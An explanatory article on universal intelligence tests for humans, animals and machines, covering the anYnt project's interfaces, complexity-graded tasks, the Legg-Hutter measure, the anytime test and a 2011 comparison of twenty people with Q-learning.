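# One intelligence test for people and AI systems, with a different interface for each

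## Task, interface and subject

A universal intelligence test is a single test for people, animals and machines. Most tests in use are much narrower. An IQ test is designed for an adult who can read and follow instructions, and psychologists who compare species often design a separate experiment for each. Between 2010 and 2013, José Hernández-Orallo of the Polytechnic University of Valencia, David Dowe of Monash University in Australia and several colleagues worked on a universal test in their anYnt project. They planned to give every subject the same problem and change only how the subject perceives it, acts on it and receives rewards.

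*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) describes the project's first working test, which takes place in a world of a few cells with one-way links between them. The subject and two objects named Good and Evil move between the cells. Good drops a positive reward in its cell, Evil drops a negative one, and the subject collects whatever is in the cell where it lands. Good and Evil repeat a fixed pattern of moves, so a subject does well if it works out the pattern and reaches Good's next cell in time.

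Suppose there are three cells, with Good and the subject in the first and Evil in the third. A learning program receives this situation as the string `101|000|010`. Each group of digits stands for one cell, and its digits record whether Good, Evil and the subject are present, in that order. A person taking the same test sees coloured squares with plain symbols on them (a later section covers the 2011 experiment).

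| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation in the task | Good and the subject | nobody | Evil |
| What the program receives | 101 | 000 | 010 |
| What the person sees | square with ★ and ○ | empty square | square with ◆ |

The task is what the two displays share: the cells, links, movement rules and rewards. It would stay the same if someone read the positions aloud or if the subject felt them as raised pins. The interface translates between the task and one particular subject. It turns positions into characters, squares or pins, and turns a mouse click or a number back into a move. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) therefore describes a universal test as one task with an unlimited supply of possible interfaces, from which the examiner has to find one for each individual.

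The subject is whoever or whatever takes the test, but it can be hard to decide what the subject includes. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo count a person with pen and paper as a hybrid, a different kind of subject from the person alone. It is similarly unclear whether a language model's harness, the software that passes observations to the model and decides what context it keeps, is part of the subject.

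The cell test is also an environment, meaning a task that responds to what the subject does. The format comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. At each step the subject receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and answers with an action *a*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), write the whole exchange as one growing history:

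$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

In the cell test, the subject observes the contents of the cells, acts by following a link or staying put, and receives a reward between −1 and 1. The first reward is always 0 because the subject has not acted yet, and each later reward depends on the previous action. The score is the average reward over the exercise, and a subject that acts at random has an expected score of about 0.

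This format is attractive partly because it needs no instructions. According to an article in The Conversation, comparative psychologists had to work without language, even when explaining the test, so they used rewards and penalties. Rewards also need an interface suited to the subject. A program can take a reward as a number, an animal usually needs food, and a person in the anYnt test saw a green circle with an upward arrow or a red circle with a downward one.

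### When nobody adapts the test

If an examiner gave everyone the same written test and a pencil, with no adaptations, a person with locked-in syndrome would score zero. The syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brain stem. It leaves the person conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs, and in its classical form they can only blink and move their eyes vertically. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes how patients can communicate by blinking once for no and twice for yes, or by looking at letters on a board. With a board and enough time, the same person could answer a good part of the test.

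Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use the case of Kate Allatt, whom others took to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* reports a similar mistake, which lasted two decades until repeated behavioural examinations and brain imaging showed that the patient, a man of 41, was fully conscious and could communicate. One reason for such mistakes is that, according to *Locked–in Syndrome in a Nigerian male with Multiple Sclerosis*, many clinicians do not routinely check whether an apparently unconscious patient can blink or move the eyes up and down, and it is often a relative or a nurse who notices.

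A better interface will not necessarily produce a high score. Voity and colleagues report that many locked-in patients have lasting trouble with mental calculation, working memory and problem solving, partly from the injury and perhaps partly from years of isolation. A cognitive test should detect those problems, but it can do so only if the patient has some way to answer. Even then, a time limit that suits speech would make slow blinking look like slow thinking. Voity and colleagues also insist that the method of communication must fit the individual, so one interface would not suit all locked-in patients.

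### What a fair interface may change

If examiners may redesign the interface for each subject, they need a rule that stops them from making the test easier for subjects they favour. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that an interface must neither add nor hide information about the task.

A screen that highlights the cell Good is about to enter would be a breach by addition, because it gives away the pattern the subject is supposed to discover. Some of Insa Cabrera's results suggest how much such a leak could raise the subject's reward. In one environment of eight cells, a simple hand-written program that saw only the current positions, and stepped towards Good whenever it could, averaged a reward of about 0.5. A second program, which could see where Good and Evil would move next, averaged about 0.83. The two programs differ in other small ways, but averages over 300 randomly generated environments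 gave similar results.

A screen that leaves Evil out would break the rule in the other direction. With three cells there are 18 arrangements, since the subject can be in any cell and Good and Evil never share one. Without Evil, the screen can show only nine pictures, so each picture stands for two arrangements, one of which may be much more dangerous than the other.

This way of counting leads to a mathematical version of the rule. *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) defines an interface as a bijection, a one-to-one translation that works in both directions. Each of the 18 arrangements has its own picture, with no pictures left over, so no subject has to confuse two situations that another subject can tell apart.

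By this strict standard, the anYnt displays are not perfectly matched. The person's screen draws a thicker border around the cells they can reach, while the program's string, as Insa Cabrera describes it, records only who is in each cell. The links between cells stay fixed during an exercise, so the program can learn by trial where its actions lead, but the person can see this without trying. The person's advantage is probably small in a world of three cells and larger in a world of nine.

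A bigger difficulty is that a perfect bijection can still ruin a test. Encrypt the screen, and every arrangement still has its own picture, but hardly anyone could read it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the point with RSA, a standard encryption scheme. A reader with infinite computing power could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so in Claude Shannon's classical theory both carry the same information about anything one might want to predict. For a real reader the encrypted version is nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader is able to use:

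$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average error the reader can achieve in predicting *Y* with no evidence, and the second is the lowest the reader can achieve after seeing *X*. Both terms use the logarithmic error of information theory. The difference equals Shannon's quantity if *V* contains every conceivable method, but it is close to zero if *V* contains only what a person can do with a page of encrypted text.

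*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a sharper version. The task is to find the parity of a selection of bits from a random string of *n* bits, that is, whether the selection contains an odd or even number of ones. When the reader can see the string, the work grows only in proportion to *n*. Suppose the reader instead sees the output of a one-way permutation applied to the string, which is a one-to-one scrambling that is easy to carry out and infeasible to undo. The output still contains all *n* bits of information, but no reader whose running time grows as a polynomial in *n* can do noticeably better than guessing on a randomly chosen parity. The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, which nobody has proved, and it concerns what happens as *n* grows large.

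So a fair interface must also be easy to read, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that the bijection needs further constraints because of the computation it requires. But how easy an interface is to read depends on the subject. The learning program in the anYnt test keeps a table with an entry for each string it has encountered, and it makes no use of what the digits mean. It would learn exactly as well if the 18 strings were replaced with 18 fixed nonsense codes, but a person would find the codes much harder to work with. There does not seem to be a single scale of readability for matching the two interfaces.

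Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect people to score much better with the picture than with the anYnt string, even though converting the string into the picture takes almost no computation. They therefore look for the interface with which each subject does best, a search covered in its own section below.

### Human assumptions in the interface and in the task

If the designers had drawn Evil as a skull, the mapping from arrangements to pictures would still be a bijection, with 18 of each. To the learning program, the skull would be just another label. But a person would avoid it from the first move, before receiving any negative reward, and so would skip part of what the test is supposed to measure. The skull adds information only in combination with what the person already knows, which a definition based on the display alone cannot account for.

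In its chapter in Müller and Ayesh's conference volume *Revisiting Turing and His Test* (2012), the anYnt team explicitly rules out a skull and bones as the symbol for Evil, because symbols should carry no implicit meaning for the subject. Insa Cabrera also rejected letters and other linguistic signs, because they might favour people who knew them. Rewards, by contrast, were shown with symbols whose meaning was clear, because otherwise a person would have to work out whether a reward was good, which the program does not have to do. Insa Cabrera still avoided ticks and crosses for rewards. A move with a poor immediate reward can be the best one available if it brings the subject closer to later rewards, and a cross would wrongly mark it as an error.

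The skull is an example of an anthropomorphic assumption, a feature of a test that takes human senses, knowledge, bodies or goals for granted. This assumption is in the interface and can be removed by changing the symbol, but one in the task is harder to remove. The anYnt team considered placing its objects on a two-dimensional grid, with moves to the left, right, up and down, but decided against it because humans and many other animals have inborn abilities for finding their way in such spaces. Presenting the grid as text would not remove this advantage. The team noted that a grid could also favour an AI system, because a programmer could build distances and directions into the system and raise its score without making it more intelligent in general. The team used a network of freely linked cells instead.

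Difficulty is another place where human standards get into a task. Test designers normally grade a question by how a sample of people performs on it, which is not much use if the next subject is a dolphin or a program. The anYnt team wanted a measure that refers to no population, and it started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For a string *x* and a computer or programming language *U*,

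$$K_U(x) = \min \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where *l(p)* is the length of program *p* in bits. The team's example is 1010101010101010. A short program can print it by repeating "10" eight times, whereas sixteen digits from coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. *U* is the reference machine, and the choice matters: a language with a built-in command for alternating digits would make the example simpler still. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* (machines that can run every possible program, given the right translation), the values differ by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. With a string of a million digits one can often ignore that constant. With sixteen digits, or an environment of three cells, it may be larger than the quantity one is trying to measure. Nor can any procedure compute the shortest length for every string, which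 is why Legg and Hutter concede in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that their own definition of intelligence, which relies on Kolmogorov complexity, cannot serve directly as a test.

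## Designing tasks without human content

No procedure can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, but a closely related measure is computable, and Hernández-Orallo had been using it to grade the difficulty of test questions since the late 1990s. In 1998 he and Minaya-Collado presented the C-test, a set of letter series for the subject to continue. The questions look much like those in an ordinary IQ test, but the designers calculated how hard each one was.

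They used a measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, known as Kt:

$$Kt_U(x) = \min \{\, l(p) + \log \mathrm{time}(U, p, x) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Kolmogorov complexity counts only the program's length, *l(p)*. Levin's Kt adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the program takes, so doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of program. This makes the search for the best program finite. Anyone looking for the shortest program may wait forever on a candidate that never stops, because no general method can identify all such programs. With Kt, the examiner can set a ceiling using a program that simply lists the letters, which always works, and drop any candidate once its length and running time push it above that ceiling.

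Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples from the test:

| Series | Complexity | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, … | 9 | m |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | 12 | g |
| c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | 14 | d |

In the first series, each letter comes three places after the previous one, so the answer is m. A program that prints the series needs a starting letter, an instruction to write the current letter, another to move three places along, and a loop. The second series needs two rules because it alternates between a sequence that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e). A series' complexity is roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that prints it. The designers used series with complexities from 7 to 14, because those below 7 looked trivial to them and those above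 14 were very hard.

Any finite series fits many rules. Someone could continue a, d, g, j with another a, assuming that the four letters repeat. The designers therefore kept a series only if its simplest rule explained every letter and no other rule of similar complexity fit. This also reduced, but did not remove, the influence of the reference machine used to measure complexity. The tasks still have some human content, since subjects must know the order of the Latin alphabet.

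Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado gave people the C-test and a standard IQ test, and found a high correlation between the results. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the experimental procedure amateur and point out that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. In any case, a correlation among people provides little evidence about whether the test works for machines.

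### The dispute over IQ tests for machines

The plan was to give the C-test to other kinds of subject next. Then Pritika Sanghi wrote a program with Dowe that could take IQ tests, for a third-year undergraduate project at Monash that took up a quarter of a semester. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes the program, which had about 960 lines of Perl code and used a list of about 25,000 words.

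The program looks for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then runs a routine for that type. For a number series, it checks whether the numbers go up by a fixed amount, multiply by a fixed factor, or follow another pattern common in IQ tests. If a question asks for two letters that complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it can search its word list until it finds *de*. It has no routines for pictures, number grids or odd-one-out questions. On those, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing, which is a quarter of a point when there are four options.

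The program's average IQ across twelve tests was 96.27, against a human average of about 100. It did best on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, scoring between 95 and 112.5, and worst on two others, scoring 59 and 60. Sanghi and Dowe found that it struggled when a test relied on general knowledge and language. They had to retype most of the questions first, for example changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt". The 2 only counts the dots, so this is a fair interface under the rule that an interface may not add information, but the program could not have taken the tests unaided.

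According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the program could also score slightly better than people on the C-test, and it solved some of the series with high complexity. Calculating the difficulties didn't prevent this, because the format was fixed. A programmer who knows that every question will be a series can store the usual kinds of rule in advance. With those rules built in, a series that needs a fairly long program on the reference machine needs only a short one. People who are good at letter series are usually good at other mental tasks too, but this didn't hold for the Perl program, which could not have solved a maze.

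Some programs solve series without such a stock of ready-made rules. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* presents a system that looks for patterns using a version of Kolmogorov complexity restricted to a model of human cognition with limited resources. It solved 28 of the 38 number series in a published IQ test. Its method is more general than a list of progressions, but the score covers only one kind of question.

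In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that machines should take IQ tests. IBM's program Watson had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and Detterman thought human intelligence tests would be a better measure of a computer than a quiz. He offered to put together a new set of tests with the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research. The tests would have two levels, and programmers would know the types of question in advance only at the first. Only a machine that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent".

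Dowe and Hernández-Orallo agreed with much of this. They thought IQ tests were better than chess, quizzes or the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. But they objected that somebody has to choose the questions. Since a student's program could already pass some IQ tests, the board would have to pick questions that people can answer and current machines cannot. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, work the same way. As machines improved, the board would have to keep replacing the questions, and the results would show how far people were ahead of that year's machines.

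They also argued that the statistics behind IQ do not apply to machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to a general factor called *g*. Estimating how closely a test is related to *g* requires a population, and there is no natural population of machines. A programmer can write a machine that fails every easy question and gets the difficult ones right. How closely a task is related to *g* in people also does not predict how easy it is for machines. In people, arithmetic is only weakly related to *g* and series completion is strongly related to it, but programs could already do well at both.

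Detterman's second level is a better safeguard than this reply suggests, since nobody can write routines for a type of question they have never seen. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that the Perl program may only qualify for the first level, although they note that it passed tests it had not been given before. But the questions would stop being secret once people had used them, and they would still depend on human knowledge. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted questions whose difficulty follows from a mathematical definition, for testing a machine about which the examiner knows nothing.

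In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a "human-agnostic" test for the most advanced AI models. The test draws on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference, and avoids questions whose answers people have chosen in advance.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

One way to stop programmers from preparing for a format is to include every possible format. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a subject's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

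$$\Upsilon(\pi, U) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K_U(\mu)} \cdot E\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i^{\mu,\pi}\right)$$

Here π is the subject, μ is an environment, and *r* with the index *i* is the reward the subject receives at step *i*. The inner sum adds up all the rewards in one environment, and *E* averages this total over chance outcomes. The term in front of *E* is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. The outer sum adds the weighted averages for every environment to give the subject's intelligence, Υ.

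These weights are called the universal distribution. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Favouring short programs also agrees with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A subject that follows this principle will do well on this measure.

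The definition is very broad. Unlike the C-test, it covers planning as well as prediction, because the subject's actions affect what happens next. But an examiner cannot use it as it stands, because it involves infinitely many environments with infinitely many steps in each, and nobody can compute all the weights.

Sampling environments at random and stopping after a fixed number of steps would not be enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that an environment of complexity 1 would make up half of the sample. They estimate that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would account for about 95% of the total weight. Many of these would be useless, such as one that always returns the same observation and reward whatever the subject does. The choice of reference machine also affects the simplest environments most.

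The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested using only environments above some minimum complexity, but then the test could not distinguish between subjects of low ability. Complex environments also take longer to learn, and a long program does not guarantee a difficult task. For example, an environment might offer two actions at each step and do something interesting only after one particular sequence of 20 actions. Its program may be very long, but a subject choosing 20 actions at random has less than a one-in-a-million chance of triggering anything interesting.

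An environment with a short program can also be hard. The rules of Go are short, so a program for the game need not be long, but playing Go well is extremely hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe answer that learning a game's rules is different from playing it perfectly. They are right, but this means that program length mainly measures how hard an environment is to describe. A subject's reward also depends on how hard it is to act well after learning the rules.

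Legg and Hutter's limit on rewards can also make their measure give too little credit for learning. To keep the inner sum finite, they require the total expected reward in any environment to be at most 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example has three buttons and a ball that appears at random in one of three cells. Pressing the matching button earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. A robot that always presses the first button can expect a total of 1/3. A subject that guesses five times, works out the rule and never makes another mistake can expect about 0.35, barely more than the robot, because only 1/32 of the reward is left by then.

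### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn this definition into a test that an examiner could run. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test goes on.

The rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in the cell test, and the score is their average. If the rewards were all positive and the examiner added them up, every subject's score would rise during the session, even if the subject pressed buttons at random. Averaging avoids this problem and removes the need to make early rewards larger than late ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider it unethical to punish living subjects, but a negative reward need not be a punishment. An ape could receive two pieces of fruit for a high reward, one for a middling reward and nothing for a low one.

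They also required environments to be balanced, which means that random play has an expected reward of zero. One of their examples again has three cells and three buttons, but now with a white ball and a black ball. The subject earns 1 for choosing the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. Only four arrangements occur, all equally often:

| Arrangement | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
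|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| white, empty, black | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 0.5, because the white ball is often in the first cell and the black ball never is. One that always presses either of the other buttons averages −0.25. Pressing buttons at random therefore averages zero, the mean of the three buttons' scores. A subject that always follows the white ball scores 1. Because zero matches the average score for random behaviour in every balanced environment, it is reasonable to average scores from different ones.

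Tasks must also be reward-sensitive. Whatever the subject has done so far, it must have two ways of continuing, of the same length and within a set number of steps, that lead to different total rewards. The subject may make a mistake it can't undo, as long as its later choices still affect its reward. Many familiar games break this rule. In draughts, a player can reach a position where every move loses against a good opponent, and the examiner learns nothing from the rest of the game. Giving more points for a slower defeat would fix this.

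Environments must also respond quickly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore adapted Levin's Kt complexity. Their version is the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a limited number of steps. An environment that takes hours to respond gets a high complexity, so the test rarely selects it.

The test then has to find the right level for a subject about which the examiner knows nothing. It starts with a complexity of 1 and a session of one microsecond. After each session the examiner records the average reward *R*, moves to an environment the subject has not seen, and updates the complexity ξ and the session time τ:

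$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \frac{\xi R}{2} \qquad\qquad \tau \leftarrow \tau + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

The next environment is more complex after a success and simpler after a failure, and the time grows by half either way. The final score is the average of *R* over all sessions.

Linking the change in complexity to the size of the reward prevents a form of cheating. If every failure lowered the complexity by the same amount, a subject could score 1 on an easy environment, deliberately score −0.01 on the next to return to the easy one's complexity, and keep an average of almost 0.5 without facing hard environments. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the complexity by half, and the subject needs a reward of −2/3 to undo the increase, so alternating between the two gives an average of only 1/6.

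The timing is harder to defend. Sessions grow from one microsecond to more than a second over the first 35 rounds, which together take about three seconds. A person can do nothing in that time and gets 35 zeros. After 50 rounds, or about 21 minutes, a person who averaged 0.5 in the last 15 would score 0.15, while a program fast enough to average 0.5 from the start would score 0.5. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but its effect shrinks very slowly because each session is 50% longer than the one before. If the person kept averaging 0.5, reaching a score of 0.25 would take about seven weeks. The test also never repeats an environment, so the simplest ones would be gone before the person could make a first move.

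Hernández-Orallo and Dowe offer ways to test a subject that may be slow. The examiner can start with longer sessions if something is known about the subject, or use a second version of the test that counts steps instead of time. They suggest giving an unknown subject both versions. A low score on the timed version and a high score on the other would indicate that the subject is intelligent but slow.

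Gamez (2021) makes the more basic objection that universal measures of intelligence depend on goals and rewards. For instance, an ape that has had enough fruit may stop trying, which would lower its score even though its intelligence had not changed. Gamez proposes measuring how accurately a system predicts what will happen, and in preliminary experiments this measure tracked changes in the intelligence of an agent in a maze. This avoids having to choose a reward, but an examiner testing an animal would still have to infer its predictions from its behaviour.

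Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, acknowledges that the tests developed from this work have been used very little. Calculating the complexity of environments takes a lot of computation, although the designers can do it in advance. In 2010, he and Dowe did not settle how long a person or an ape would have to play to get a reliable score, or whether playing that long would be practical.

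### The environment class Λ

The anytime test sets conditions for its environments but does not supply the environments themselves. Generating programs at random and keeping only the balanced, reward-sensitive ones would take far too much computation and might not be possible. *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (Hernandez-Orallo, 2010) therefore introduced a class, Λ, in which every environment meets the conditions by design.

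Λ is a more general version of a simple game that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe, in which Good and Evil move around a nine-by-nine grid and the subject's reward depends on how close it is to each of them. The trouble with a grid is that people and many animals already know how to find their way around one. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* adds that a grid could put blind people and some animals at a disadvantage.

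A graph is a set of points with links between them. In a grid, which is a special kind of graph, the links follow a regular pattern, so moving left and then right brings the subject back to where it started. The links in Λ follow no set pattern. Each cell has one outgoing link for every action, and one of the actions always means staying put. At least two links from each cell must lead to different cells, so the subject always has a choice. Every cell must also be reachable from every other, so the subject can never get trapped.

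Here is a small graph that satisfies these rules:

| From | Stay | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | cell 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 |
| Cell 2 | cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 3 |
| Cell 3 | cell 3 | cell 1 | cell 3 |

Knowing about left and right doesn't help here. Action A moves the subject around the three cells in a circle, and action B always leads to cell 3. A subject can get from cell 1 to cell 2 in one step, but must go through cell 3 to get back.

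Good and Evil run the same program but start in different cells, chosen at random, and leave opposite rewards. This keeps the environment balanced, because every exercise has an equally likely counterpart in which Good and Evil have swapped places and all the rewards have changed sign. A subject that moves at random can therefore expect an average reward of zero. If the program would bring Good and Evil to the same cell, one of them, picked at random, makes its move and the other stays where it is.

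Suppose the program repeats "A, A, stay". Good and the subject start in cell 1, and Evil starts in cell 3. Good then visits cells 2, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 1 before the cycle begins again, and Evil is always one place behind it in the circle. All three move at the same time, so the subject has to choose before it sees where Good is going. A subject that works out the pattern and makes the same moves as Good earns the full reward at every step.

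A less thoughtful subject might head for the cell where Good is now. Whenever Good moves on, Evil takes its place, so this subject meets Evil twice as often as Good. With rewards of 1 and −1, it would average −0.4 over 20 steps, well below random play. Even this small example therefore separates a subject that predicts from one that only reacts. Chasing Good can work in other environments, and the hand-written program in the previous section averaged about 0.5 by doing so in one of them.

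In the full version of Λ, after Good or Evil leaves a cell, the reward there shrinks at each step, for example by half, so a subject that arrives one step late still gets something. The prototype test, Λone, deletes old rewards immediately, so the subject has to be in the right cell at the right time.

Λone consists of seven exercises, from three cells in the first to nine in the last. Each exercise has ten steps for every cell beyond the first, so the exercises range from 20 to 80 steps and total 350. At the designers' estimate of four seconds per step, a person needs about 23 minutes. The patterns that Good and Evil follow have about as many moves as there are cells, which leaves time to discover a pattern and then use it.

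Take a subject that plays the three-cell exercise and, in 20 steps, lands in Good's cell nine times, in Evil's four times and in an empty cell seven times. If the rewards are 1 and −1, its score, the average reward per step, is

$$\frac{9 - 4}{20} = 0.25$$

An average of 0.25 over 20 steps is better than the zero expected from random play, but it is weak evidence of intelligence. If random players were equally likely to be in any of the three cells at each step, about one in nine would do at least this well. In the nine-cell exercise, which has 80 steps, practically no random player would reach 0.25. The average also does not show whether the subject learned during the exercise. The subject might have met Good twice and Evil four times in the first ten steps, then Good seven times and Evil not at all in the last ten, for an average of −0.2 in the first half and 0.7 in the second.

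Λone leaves out much of the theory. Every subject gets seven exercises of preset size and length, so the test does not adapt to the subject's level or speed. Good and Evil do not react to the subject, although the full class allows agents that react to what they see and can carry out any computation. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had stressed that natural intelligence evolved among other living things. They cited an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues in which young children and chimpanzees had similar skills with physical objects, but the children were better at dealing with others. A random environment will almost never contain anything intelligent, so they suggested adding agents of about the same ability as the subject. Λone has no such agents, which may be one reason why Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, did not find the gap they expected between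 people and a simple learning algorithm.

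## The 2011 experiment with twenty people and a learning algorithm

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues recruited 20 PhD students, researchers and teaching staff, aged between 20 and 50, from a university department. Insa-Cabrera expected them to be intellectually stronger on average than the general population. Each person took the prototype test, which has seven exercises of three to nine cells, totals 350 steps and takes a little over 20 minutes.

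The machine subject was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It took the same 20 tests, with the same links between cells and the same moves by Good and Evil. The team never put a person and the algorithm on the board together, because an extra player would have needlessly complicated the task.

Subjects could see the contents of every cell throughout, although the class Λ also allows environments that hide part of the world. Subjects had to find out which object was Good and where it would go next.

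### How Q-learning plays

Q-learning keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates how much reward will follow if the algorithm takes that action in that situation, with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm takes the action with the highest entry, receives a reward, and corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

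Here, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *r* is the reward and *s′* is the next situation. The "max" term is the highest entry in the row for *s′*. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the entry, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The team used α = 0.05 and γ = 0.35. They also shifted the reward range from [−1, 1] to [0, 2] and started every entry at 2.

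A learning rate of 0.05 looks far too slow for an exercise of 20 steps. But suppose the algorithm's first move takes it to Evil's cell. The shifted reward is 0 and the best entry in the next row is still 2, so the new entry is

$$2 + 0.05 \times (0 + 0.35 \times 2 - 2) = 1.935$$

An empty cell would have given 1.985, and Good's cell 2.035. These changes are tiny, but the algorithm always takes the highest entry, so it can learn something useful from a single visit. The next time it is in the same situation, it will repeat a move that led to Good and replace one that led to Evil or to an empty cell.

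This helps only if situations recur. The algorithm treats each string of cell contents as a separate situation, so there are 18 situations with three cells and 648 with nine. The nine-cell exercise lasts only 80 steps, so the algorithm never encounters most of the situations in its table. But some strings do recur, because Good and Evil repeat their moves.

The string also contains nothing about the past. In the three-cell example from the previous section, Good repeats "A, A, stay". When the algorithm shares a cell with Good, the string can be the same whether Good is about to move or stay. If the algorithm always acts as if Good will move, it meets Good two times out of three and averages about 0.67. A person who remembers Good's last two moves can score 1. So people could use a better strategy than any this version of Q-learning can represent, which makes the result more surprising.

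### What the twenty people saw

The algorithm needed no display, but the one for people involved a series of choices, each with a reason behind it:

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Neutral symbols for Good, Evil and the player | A familiar sign would give people a hint that the algorithm does not get |
| Arrows in green and red circles for rewards | Deciphering the rewards would cost people effort and so favour the algorithm |
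| A double border and stronger colour when the mouse is over a reachable cell | People should see easily how to act |
| No running total of rewards | A low total might discourage some people and spur others on |
| The same colours and symbols for everyone in a given exercise | The display should not favour one person over another |

In their 2012 account of the test, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that nothing on the screen should distract the subject.

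Before starting, people read short instructions explaining that the test was a series of interactive exercises, that the aim was to collect as many positive rewards as possible, and which symbol stood for the player. The instructions also warned that speed did not count and that hurrying would usually lead to poor results, but they did not identify Good or Evil. Q-learning needs no instructions because pursuing reward is built into its formula.

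### The scores

People did slightly worse than the algorithm:

| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −.444 | −.257 |

An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter in the data, found no significant difference between people and Q-learning (*P* = .506). If the two were equally good at this test, a gap at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments. The number of cells had no significant effect either (*P* = .877). Scores varied less in the larger worlds, where the exercises were longer, but the averages stayed between about 0.2 and 0.3.

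A non-significant result can hide a large difference if the experiment is too small to detect it. The team reports an *F* statistic of 0.461 for the kind of subject. With two kinds of subject, *F* is the square of the ordinary *t* statistic, so *t* is about 0.68. Dividing the gap of 0.022 by 0.68 gives a standard error of about 0.032, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of roughly 0.05 for people to a lead of roughly 0.09 for Q-learning. Random play scores 0 on this scale and constant contact with Good scores 1, so the interval rules out a big human advantage in these exercises, at least for people like these.

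Both scores were also low. In *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011) gave Q-learning much longer sessions of 10,000 steps. In one eight-cell world, its score rose to about 0.625, eventually passing the score of about 0.5 for the simple program that steps towards Good whenever it can, even though that program knows from the start which object is Good. Both figures come from a single world, so they are not directly comparable with the averages above. Still, they suggest that the 2011 comparison tested Q-learning early in its learning, and that a rule of one or two lines might have beaten both it and the people.

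### Complexity measured by compression

The number of cells is a poor guide to difficulty, since Good may follow a simple pattern in a large world or a complicated one in a small world. The team therefore estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of the pattern. They wrote the pattern as a string of digits, one for each action, and compressed it with gzip, a common program that replaces repeated stretches of text with short references to earlier ones. A shorter compressed string means a simpler pattern. In their example, the 26-digit string 20122220022222200222222002 compresses to a length of 19.

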